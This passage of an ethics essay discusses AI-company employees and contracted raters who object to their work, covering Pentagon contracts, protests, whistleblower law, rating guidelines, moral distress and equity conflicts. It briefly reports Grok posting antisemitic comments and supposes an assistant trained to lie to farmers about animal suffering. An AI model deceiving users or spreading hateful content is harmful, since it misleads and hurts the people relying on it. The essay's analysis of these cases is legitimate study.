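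Her resignation was permissible, but it is hard to argue that it was required. A company can usually answer an objection about process by slowing down, so the obvious response is to ask it to. But OpenAI had already announced the deal, and an employee who believes that managers will rush the next decision too has some reason to leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed", according to ForkLog. In July the company published principles for its national security work that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether her resignation contributed to those principles.

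Far more people objected and stayed in their jobs. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder first counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and the total later reached nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

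In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal within days. DeepMind staff in Britain then began campaigning for union recognition, which Nolan reports would create the first union at a leading AI company.

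A similar protest had worked in 2018. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. In 2026 OpenAI was ready to sign within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Staff who persuade one company to refuse may therefore keep themselves out of a project without stopping it, unless people at its rivals refuse too. The letter addressed two companies at once, apparently for this reason.

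Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried several other ways to object before he resigned. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, says he approached Dean and other well-known researchers and proposed a set of limits for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed. Finally, he messaged the chief executive directly. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, Turner said that Google admits it can't veto uses of its models and has committed to changing their safety filters at the government's request.

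The engineer who has to change those filters is much closer to the wrong, if it is one, than Kalinowski was. She also faces a harder choice than most of the people who wrote public letters. Classification may prevent her from learning what the military does with the model, and her colleagues from discussing it with her. She would find De George's conditions hard to meet, because she may have no evidence she can lawfully show anyone. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if it is suitably constrained and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. The refusal clause was surely worth debating, but it came out through a lawful request for documents. For the engineer, declining to change the filters is safer and easier to justify than disclosure.

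Turner also asks what people owe after making a public promise. In 2018 Dean, DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the honest courses left to them after Google's deal are to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. This is fair, because other people may have relied on the pledge, including some who took jobs at Google. Turner later added that Dean had left and so honoured it. But someone could also stay and explain why they think Google's contract is enough, since it says that the company's models shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control.

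Sofia Liguori's case shows how a person can move from one response to another. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had joined DeepMind to work on sending power more efficiently through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with an internal letter to her colleagues, then spoke to the press despite restrictions in her contract. Using sick leave to stop work was less open than refusing, but she didn't hand anyone bad work.

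Google says it has safe channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori says that people there fear for their careers and feel watched, according to a BBC report relayed in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Both could be true, since Google's channels don't help staff who are afraid to use them.

### What the law and professional codes protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to managers and colleagues with the power to act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that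 could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer with moral objections to a lawful Pentagon contract would get little help from the Act.

A more general California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but not those who refuse lawful work because they think it is wrong.

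The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, and since August 2026 it has extended to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who disclose a breach publicly if they have reported it through official channels and nobody has acted in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of law, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The directive also covers animal welfare. If the policy writer found that her company was knowingly planning sheds more crowded than EU law allows, she might well have protection for reporting it, but she would have none for reporting plans for lawful sheds that she considered cruel.

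The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, comes closer to covering a purely moral disagreement. It says members should challenge rules that have an inadequate moral basis or cause recognisable harm, preferably through existing channels before breaking them, and that anyone who does break one must accept responsibility. Members should also report risks of harm, and may have to blow the whistle if leaders don't act. This fits the policy writer's situation quite well, but the society can't reinstate her if she loses her job.

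Anti-discrimination law also offers some protection. American employers must accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and federal guidelines extend this to moral convictions held as strongly as religious ones. In 2020 a British employment tribunal ruled that ethical veganism was a protected belief. A long-standing vegan on the company's staff might therefore have a legal argument for being excused from the shed plans, though hardly for deciding what the assistant does. These laws protect deep convictions of any kind, so they fit Williams's concern with integrity better than De George's concern with harm. Someone just persuaded by a good argument about chickens would have a weaker claim.

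### Where the farming rule belongs

The duty to object is the easiest of these to establish. An employee owes an objection when she believes that a decision wrongs someone, she is in a position to be heard, and speaking up won't harm her much. She doesn't have to be certain, because raising the concern lets her colleagues learn from it or correct her. Some philosophers hold that silence can make a person complicit when she had a duty to speak, as when someone knows that a colleague is harassing students and never reports it.

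Refusal is owed when four things are true:

- She still believes that the wrong is serious after hearing the best case against her view.
- Her own work would be a direct or substantial part of it.
- Doing the work wouldn't prevent something worse.
- She can refuse without ruining herself or the people who depend on her.

An employee's refusal shouldn't depend on whether an impartial observer would agree with her, which is a test De George sets for disclosure. In 1750, most respectable observers would have told a clerk in a slave-trading company that his objection was unfounded. He needed to be right about slavery and to have thought about it honestly, and his neighbours' agreement was a poor test of either. Without this requirement, some people will refuse for bad reasons. If they refuse openly and hand over what others need, the damage is usually small, and their employer can give the work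 to somebody else.

When some of these conditions fail, taking part is usually permissible as long as the person deceives nobody and has raised any objection she owes. A fair procedure makes taking part easier to justify.

The engineer may therefore train the assistant to give the long answers. These answers do farmers little harm, so even an engineer who sincerely objects to them need only tell a manager. An engineer from a farming family could reasonably ask for other work.

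The policy writer owes at least a clear objection. She may draft the rule if the meetings have left her unsure that the sheds are cruel, or if her draft has a realistic chance of protecting the part that lets the assistant discuss suffering. If neither is true and she can bear the consequences of refusing, she should refuse. A 5% chance of softening the rule is too small to justify helping with what she firmly believes is cruelty to thousands of birds. She shouldn't resign over it if she values the rest of her work, and she has nothing to disclose.

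The case for refusing would be much clearer if her managers asked her to write, in guidelines only raters would see, that the assistant should say the birds don't suffer when farmers ask, even though the company believes they do. She could refuse without taking a view on the morality of farming, because the assistant would be lying to the farmers. If the company meanwhile told the public that its assistant answered such questions honestly, she would also have something to reveal.

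## What raters can be held responsible for

If the policy writer gave in and drafted the guideline telling the assistant to deny the birds' suffering, raters would have to mark the false answers as better. The writer would know what the guideline was for and could ask for other work. A rater who needs the money, has fifteen minutes for each item and can't tell how the labels will be used seems much less to blame. But people can be less to blame for different reasons, and which reason applies affects what the rater should do next.

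A person has a justification if what they did was acceptable in the circumstances, like a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital. A person has an excuse if the act was wrong but they deserve little or no blame, like a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. The driver may do the same thing again, but the nurse has to stop as soon as someone points out the mistake. A rater who relies on an excuse can likewise lose it once they learn that what they are doing is wrong.

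People usually defend raters by pointing to their ignorance, their need for money or their lack of influence. The strength of each defense depends a good deal on where the rater works.

### Tutors at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI calls the raters who train its chatbot, Grok, "tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider published *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, which drew on internal papers and conversations with seven current and former employees. It described a document that new tutors had to read. xAI wanted tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers, and to rate them by ten principles, including being unbiased and not moralising.

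One sample prompt is a question about whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm. The approved answer is that misgendering is hurtful but the scale of the harm is very different. If a user asks whether racism can affect white people, Grok is supposed to answer with "a hard yes", and xAI classed an answer about racism's effects on marginalised groups as a violation. On a separate project, tutors trained Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

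The workers disagreed about the training. Four thought it heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one called the result "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked in the industry before, said "it's just very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions. A tutor who disliked the document would still have had to decide which items were wrong, because teaching a chatbot to encourage conspiracy theories could mislead a lot of users, while hardly anyone could object to the answer about nuclear war.

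In July 2025 Grok posted several antisemitic comments on X, Musk's social network. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it was removing them, had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, and was training "only truth-seeking". The statement doesn't connect the posts with the tutors' ratings, and it would be unfair to blame tutors without evidence of a connection. But a tutor who had thought the guidance harmless now had a reason to reconsider it.

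Belanger (2025) reports in *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* that dozens of xAI staff raised concerns when the company asked them to film their own facial expressions for training.

In September xAI laid off at least 500 tutors, about a third of the team, just after giving tutors less than a day to take tests that would decide their future roles. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that the company said it was cutting most of its generalists and planned a tenfold increase in specialists. More than a hundred others lost their jobs three days after the first layoffs, hours after a manager had said the cuts were over. xAI again made no comment. None of this shows that the company singled out tutors who had objected to its guidelines.

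### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Google hires many of its raters through contractors, including GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but some months later she had only 15 minutes to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a rater, was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject in which she had no expertise.

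In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines on hateful and explicit material. It was no longer a safety violation for the model to repeat a racial slur the user had supplied, though it still could not produce one unprompted. Google told the Guardian that its hate speech policies had not changed. However, it had added a clause in December 2024 allowing exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, as in education or art.

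Google had also made it harder to decline a task. Raters used to skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise", such as coding or maths. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports that a new rule required them to rate whatever parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that they could still skip only prompts missing a lot of information and harmful content that requires special consent forms. Neither exception covers a moral objection. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work.

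AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. The complaints may not have been the cause, because GlobalLogic had been cutting staff since the start of the year. Fortune (2025) had reported in February that a union accused the company, in a federal complaint, of forbidding raters to discuss their pay and firing one who did. That allegation concerns wages, not objections to guidelines.

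### What ignorance excuses

A GlobalLogic rater who had worked on five projects said of the ratings, "We had no idea where it was going". 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a woman it calls Katya, who wrote model answers for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Her managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose AI she was training or what for. Lepora and Goodin argue that ignorance excuses a person who could not have found out, which seems to apply to Katya.

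But a rater can often see what a label rewards without knowing how it will be used. The xAI tutors could see the approved answers. The rater in the farming example doesn't know how many farmers will use the assistant, but does know that the plan without the warning gets the better mark. Not knowing about the client is therefore a poor excuse for a rater who objects to the guideline itself.

Ignorance can also make a rule look worse than it is. A GlobalLogic rater who had never heard of Google's exception for education and art might reasonably have thought that the company had stopped caring about slurs. Raters who have someone to ask therefore have a good reason to ask before refusing.

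A more difficult kind of ignorance is not noticing that there is a moral question. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. On one project, refugees in Sofia sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a client's list that included "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, was puzzled that anyone might find this hard. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on a photograph and pointing to the area around the eyes.

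Miceli and colleagues found that annotators rarely questioned clients' categories. One reviewer in Buenos Aires was sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded she had been wrong all along. People at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects, and accepted that "the one who is paying" may decide what an image means. If everyone around Ali treats the categories as obvious, it is hard to blame him for doing the same.

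This was image labelling in 2019, and the excuse is weaker for people who rate chatbots on slurs or politics. Many of them have plainly noticed the moral questions, but they may still lack time to think about them. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and explain how their own background had influenced each rating. The exercise prompted some of them to change their minds, but it took 32 minutes on average for only two rounds of rating.

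When ignorance excuses a rater, whoever kept the rater uninformed may be at fault. An intern at the Sofia company suspected that clients preferred a contractor "that doesn't ask too many questions". *Locating Risk* (2025), an interview study of people who design annotation tasks, found that some were very aware of possible harms while a few just followed directives from above. Raters can be told more. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across cultures, volunteers in Taiwan learned the purpose of their tasks beforehand and could decline or withdraw without penalty. Letting them leave was easy because they were volunteers on a research project, but explaining the purpose would be easy for a company too.

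### Needing the money

The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median pay was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, but the figures fit Katya's story. She had lost her work in content marketing to AI and was saving for a flat when Mercor cancelled her first project within days. Another offer came on a Sunday evening. She signed, had the briefing 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep.

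Need can excuse the work, and sometimes it makes the work permissible. Suppose a rater would lose a month's rent by refusing to mark thirty shed plans. The labels will almost certainly change nothing for any bird, and few of us would say that the rater has to refuse. People don't have to risk their homes to avoid making a tiny contribution to a wrong, though this isn't a justification in Walzer's sense.

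If a rater approves an answer about chemotherapy without being able to judge it, because a supervisor wants more items finished, a patient may rely on that answer. The rater's need for money could greatly reduce the blame, but the patient would still have a complaint, and the supervisor would have much more to answer for. The rater should at least note that nobody competent has checked the answer.

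Pressure also varies between employers. xAI had been advertising tutors' jobs at $35 to $65 an hour, more than twice the median in the union's survey. A tutor on that pay can usually save enough to look for other work, though one with debts or sick parents might not. A short time limit is also a better excuse for mistakes than for choices, because a rater in a hurry may miss a false statement about ventilation but can quickly see that the guideline marks down a warning about suffering.

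### Having little influence

A rater who says "my labels hardly matter" is claiming to have done less, which isn't really an excuse, because an excuse would make the rater less at fault for what they did. If the claim is true, it lowers the rater's contribution in Lepora and Goodin's formula, but for Kutz it doesn't change what the rater has joined.

If Google is right that ratings only help to measure its systems, a GlobalLogic label contributes less than one that trains a model directly. But measurements still help a company decide what to release. Jackson-Artis said that she also entered information into the model, and Google's statement about ratings doesn't settle how much influence that work had.

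Raters have very little say over the rules, and at GlobalLogic they could not always keep their own answers. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. A rater who gave way in such a meeting can reasonably claim to have had little influence over the final label.

But a rater who has no say over a rule can still affect the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case one labeller who misreports preferences can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. The result concerns a training method designed for labellers with diverse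 preferences, and it doesn't show that one rater among thousands can usually do this. Still, a rater who secretly departs from the guidelines can't assume that the effect will be small or that it will affect only chickens and farmers.

### Scoring by the guideline, by conscience, or not at all

Suppose 20 raters compare two shed plans under the farming rule. Nineteen, including the rater who objects, mark the plan without the welfare warning as better, and one misreads the guidelines and marks the other. The table shows how the labels change if the objecting rater does something else. The gap is the difference between the two plans' reward model scores that best fits the labels.

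| What the rater does | Labels for each plan (without warning, with warning) | Gap | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by the guideline | 19, 1 | 2.94 | How well the plans fit the rule, but nothing about the objection |
| Scores by conscience | 18, 2 | 2.20 | Something false about how well the plans fit the rule |
| Skips the item | 18, 1 | 2.89 | That someone declined, and why, if the rater gives a reason |

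Scoring by the guideline isn't lying, even for a rater who thinks the guideline is cruel, because the company has asked which plan fits its rule better and the rater has answered correctly. Similarly, a driving examiner who thinks a speed limit is too low can honestly record that a candidate broke it. The rater's contribution to the sheds is a separate question.

For the same reason, scoring by conscience is dishonest here. The company will treat the label as a judgement about its rule when it is a protest. OpenAI faced a comparable deception from a different motive. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for getting AI to do the work, so the company was paying for human judgements and receiving AI ones.

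A rater may still follow their conscience where the guidelines allow discretion. If both plans fit the rule equally well and one gives the birds more space, the rater can prefer that one without misleading anybody.

If the company instead asks raters which answer they themselves prefer, honesty requires them to score by conscience rather than guess what the company wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, found that the threat of non-payment drives workers, particularly in poorer countries, to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. Suppose six of the 20 raters prefer the plan with the warning. Honest labels would be 14 to 6, with a gap of 0.85. If five of the six guess instead, the labels are 19 to 1, and the engineers will think that 95% of raters prefer the plan without the warning when only 70% do. Those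 five have misreported their views, but the threat to their pay is a fairly good excuse.

Munir and colleagues also object that engineers treat disagreement as noise and remove it, even though it often reflects real differences in experience and values. That objection seems right for questions of preference. But when a rater is asked whether an answer fits a rule, their moral disagreement with the rule isn't evidence either way, so it belongs in a comment.

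Skipping an item is honest if the rater gives the real reason. A rater who ticks "I lack the expertise" to avoid rating a shed plan has told a small lie, and managers may respond to the wrong problem. In the project that built *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, a high rate of discarded items led staff to re-examine either the prompts or the annotators' readiness. They would probably have mistaken an unexplained moral refusal for a problem with the prompts or the training. Skipping can also distort a survey of preferences. If all six raters who prefer the warning skip the item, the labels are 14 to 0 against it instead of 14 to 6.

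Under a rule like Google's, a rater can't simply skip a task. The best remaining option is probably to score by the guideline and object in the note, though the company intends the notes for gaps in knowledge and may do nothing with them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests collecting more than a choice between two answers, such as a third option or some context. This is meant to make training harder to manipulate, but a box for "fits the rule, and I object to the rule" would also let raters be honest without losing the task.

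### Whether raters have power together

Someone might reply that raters have little influence only because they act alone. One organiser estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). If most of them refused to apply a guideline, Google could hardly replace them within a week. On this view, raters who could organise and don't are partly responsible for rules they could have stopped.

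Raters are organising. In April 2025, GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning against poor pay. According to AFP, the association also wants a code of conduct with rest breaks and psychological support for people who handle harmful content.

The law gives raters limited help. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google must bargain with writers and design analysts at the contractor Accenture Flex. Those workers aren't raters, but the principle would matter to raters because a contractor can't bargain over guidelines that only its client can change. Google and the union have each appealed the ruling, according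 to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). Contracts can also limit workers' legal options. The Dutch research group SOMO reports that one platform Google used made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

These campaigns are mostly about pay, security and health, so they show little about what raters could achieve against a guideline they think immoral. Raters would also have to agree on which guidelines are immoral. The xAI tutors who talked to Business Insider disagreed even on whether their work was unusual, and a union that included both vegans and chicken farmers' children would struggle to adopt a position on shed plans. It could more easily demand that members be allowed to skip an item on moral grounds, and say so, without losing pay.

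If raters have a power only when thousands of people coordinate, no single rater is to blame for failing to use it alone. But a rater who hears that colleagues are collecting signatures for a joint demand, and could sign without much risk, can no longer say that they could do nothing.

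## What the work costs people and who should bear it

Doing work they believe is wrong can harm people in four ways. It may distress them, and their beliefs may gradually change to fit the job. Their employer may restrict what they say in public, and if they object, they may lose money or damage their careers. A company could take on some of these burdens, but people disagree about whether it should.

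### Moral distress

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 while writing about nurses. By his definition, a person in moral distress is sure what ought to be done, but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to do it (quoted in VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, 2025). A nurse might be sure that a dying patient shouldn't have another operation, but still have to prepare him for it because the surgeon has decided to operate.

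Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral dilemmas, in which a person can't tell which option is right. He thought that calling the nurses' problems dilemmas made them seem less serious, because it drew attention away from the hospital and the colleagues who stood in the nurses' way.

AI developers face many decisions where each side has reasonable arguments. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, interviewed 55 developers about such decisions in 2020 and 43 in 2023. A policy writer who can't make up her mind about chicken sheds is ambivalent in this way. If she would have preferred another rule but finds the company's acceptable, she merely disagrees. She suffers moral distress only if she believes she knows what the assistant should do and her position prevents her from acting on that belief. She may be mistaken, and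 the rater and the engineer could each be distressed by a different half of the farming rule, so distress alone doesn't show that the company decided wrongly.

*Moral distress*, a study of nursing staff in dementia care, explains the two kinds of moral distress that Jameton distinguished in 1993. Initial distress is the frustration and anger people feel when they meet an obstacle. Reactive distress comes later, if they did nothing about it. The policy writer might feel initial distress in the meetings and reactive distress after drafting the rule without objecting. Putting her objection in writing might spare her some of the reactive distress, though this is only a guess.

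The idea of moral injury comes from work with military veterans. In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) describe it as damage to the conscience of someone who commits, witnesses or fails to prevent acts that violate their moral beliefs. They think it affects data labellers and staff who deal with harmful content. They also think it often follows praise or promotion for work that troubles the person who did it. They call for more research and offer no figures on technology workers.

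VanderWeele and colleagues define moral distress more broadly than Jameton did, as distress from an experience that threatens someone's beliefs about right and wrong, or their sense that they, other people or institutions are good. If it persists, they call it moral injury. A policy writer who sleeps badly for a week after drafting the farming rule is distressed. If she still can't trust her own judgement three years later, she may have a moral injury. The broad definition probably suits clinicians, who want to help whatever caused the distress. Jameton's is more useful for deciding who should bear the burden, because it includes an obstacle that somebody might be able to remove.

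### What developers and moderators report

There is little direct evidence about AI staff. Some of the best comes from Griffin's interviews with 40 AI developers around the world in 2022. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years they hadn't known the ethical thing to do. When she asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers, 9 said there was nowhere to go, and none mentioned a code of ethics.

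Four developers described distress in Jameton's sense, and three of them left the team or the company because of it. One had been "pretty sure" how to deal with an ethical problem, but the company had made commitments to customers, so the aim became making the product look good on paper and releasing it on time. This developer expected to be sued for talking to the press, and ridiculed or dismissed for talking to senior managers. The developer who stayed said companies blacklist people who break their rules.

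Four out of 40 is a small number to generalise from. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 23%, and Griffin's developers had volunteered to talk about ethics. She may also have missed some cases of moral distress, because she asked whether the developers were ever unsure what was right. People in moral distress are sure, so some may have answered no and never told her about it.

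Developers' authority to act on a possible harm also varied. In the same interviews, 17 said they could pause a project or withdraw a system to investigate, 13 could only take the matter to a manager, and 7 had no such authority.

There is better data on content moderators, but it measures psychological distress in general. For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa using a standard ten-question distress scale. They found moderate-to-severe or severe distress in 55% of them. The rate was 78% among those who had worked on Meta's platforms and 47% among those who had worked on TikTok. In 15 interviews, moderators blamed poor pay, toxic workplaces and failed wellness programmes as well as the content. The scale has no questions about morality, so a moderator who agrees with every rule could score as high as one who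 hates them. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which may mean that the harm lasts or that the worst affected leave.

Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 people in more senior jobs dealing with online harm. Many felt responsible for other people's safety but had limited power to protect it. Their situation sounds like that of Jameton's nurses, although Shulruff and Menking didn't measure moral distress either. Most research that measures it comes from healthcare. Even there, few researchers have followed people over time, according to *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury*, a review of studies of health and social care workers. Some developers clearly suffer moral distress and leave because of it, but we don't know how many do or how long it lasts.

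### Beliefs that change to fit the job

Distress can also fade because people stop believing that their work is wrong. They feel better, and a survey would record an improvement.

Ten of the developers Griffin interviewed said that the aim of their occupation depends on who employs them. That aim might be health in a hospital, justice in a law firm and perhaps only accuracy at a weapons manufacturer. A single interview can't show that anyone's moral views changed with their job, though such a change is easy to imagine.

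Changing one's mind isn't always a loss. After a year of talking to farmers and vets, the policy writer may have learned that the sheds are less cruel than she thought. She could check by asking herself what she now knows about chickens that she didn't know before. If she can't name anything, she has probably just got used to the rule.

Carlsmith worried about this before he joined Anthropic. He thought people easily absorb the views of those around them and that an AI company could be an echo chamber. He had already published many of his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he wouldn't promise that his views would never move towards theirs, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, but someone whose judgement was about to drift would probably think the same, and Bengio says his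 own motivated reasoning lasted for years. Carlsmith's published views are the better protection, because other people can compare them with what he says later.

### Speech and equity

Carlsmith also agreed beforehand on what he could write. Anthropic has to approve public writing specifically about his work there, including his work on Claude's values. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to make writing somewhat harder. If they kept him from writing as much as he wanted, he would count that as a strong reason to leave.

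These terms are fairly generous. In the same announcement, Carlsmith said that Anthropic had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. But the terms restrict the subject a policy writer would have most to say about. She could publish an essay against intensive farming, or against the race to build superintelligence, but she would need permission to explain what is wrong with the farming rule. A company has some reason to require permission, since people speak less freely in meetings if a colleague may write about them. Still, the public loses the opinion of someone who knows how the company made the rule.

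Money can influence people even without an agreement about what they may say. Anthropic offered Carlsmith equity, which could lose much of its value if he persuaded the company to drop out of the AI race. He acknowledged this conflict of interest and recognised that it began before he owned any equity, because he would receive it only if he stayed long enough. He decided to accept the equity for now. He wanted money to give away, but also for his family, his security and the freedom to choose his own projects. He planned to live in a way that would let him leave the company comfortably.

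Commenters on his announcement argued about this. One thought that someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions, and that they couldn't recall thinking about it when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that their social circle, their stable high-status job and their fear of saying something wrong biased them much more. Someone else suggested that equity might help inside the company, since colleagues may listen more to a person whose advice would cost her money too.

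The critics are right that not noticing a bias is weak evidence against it. Giving the money away doesn't fully solve the problem, because a donor who wants charities to receive more still wants the company to do well. But the employee may be right that friends and status matter more than the money.

How much equity matters depends on the decision. Suppose the policy writer's equity is worth $400,000 (all figures here are invented). If turning intensive farmers away lowered the company's value by 0.01%, she would lose $40 by winning that argument. If she persuaded the company to stop training new models and its value halved, she would lose $200,000. So equity is a serious worry for the questions that trouble Carlsmith most, but it hardly matters for decisions about shed plans, where she has more reason to worry about her manager's opinion of her.

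An employee who turns down equity gives up their own money to remove a conflict of interest that the company's pay system created. Carlsmith considered whether companies should pay all staff, or at least safety staff, in cash without reducing their total pay. He was unsure which policy would be best, but pointed out that paying safety staff less would make those jobs less attractive to people who also care about money.

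### What a company owes its staff

According to *The moral significance of moral distress*, Jameton regarded nurses' distress as a symptom of moral failure in their institutions. This doesn't quite fit a moral compromise, because almost any rule about chicken sheds would have required somebody to carry out something they reject. A better argument is that the company gains from the compromise, by keeping farmers as customers and perhaps avoiding a public fight, and that it decides who does the work. It seems unfair to leave the burden with people who have less say and gain less, especially when the company can reduce it cheaply.

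The company could start by explaining why it chose the rule. An employee who knows the reasons can check whether she has misunderstood the rule, and may find that she can live with it. If she still objects, the company should record her dissent where the people who next revise the rule will read it. This wouldn't let her speak in public, but it would preserve what she thought before the job could change her mind. She should also be able to ask for other work without losing pay or prospects. And the company should set a date to review the rule, since it is easier to bear if it might soon change.

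Engineers have asked for similar things. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* came out of an online hackathon that the Association of Nordic Engineers and its partners held in September 2020. It recommends places where engineers can voice concerns, records of policy decisions as well as technical ones, a way to appeal, and protection for whistleblowers. It also calls for a "no-blame culture", in which people who take responsibility don't suffer if unexpected ethical problems arise. Such a culture would do little for the policy writer, who foresaw the problem and said so. The hackathon didn't test whether any of these recommendations work.

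Google already expects suppliers to offer something like an opt-out to staff who review graphic, violent or sexual content. Job descriptions should mention such content. Suppliers should acknowledge a request to opt out within one business day, and the request shouldn't harm the worker's pay, ratings or job opportunities. However, suppliers only have to consider finding the worker other work, and Google's standards for suppliers don't cover moral disagreement. Still, Google evidently thinks contractors can let workers opt out without penalizing them.

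### Who does the work instead

Opt-outs may simply move the burden to someone else. Suppose 20 raters share 200 farm comparisons a day, ten each. If eight opt out, the other 12 have nearly 17 each. The extra comparisons hardly bother those who see nothing wrong with the sheds. But suppose four of the 12 object as strongly as the eight who opted out and were afraid to say so, perhaps because they have problems with their work permits, like some of the migrant moderators in Abdelkadir and colleagues' study. Those four now do two thirds more of the disputed work than before.

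Opt-outs may also harm the work, because if everyone who worries about the birds declines it, people who don't worry about them will settle all the unclear cases. And some conscientious people won't use an opt-out. One woman told Shulruff and Menking that she sometimes wanted to stop looking at harmful material, but that if she did, "a lot of other people will see it". A policy writer who stays to protect the birds may feel just as unable to leave.

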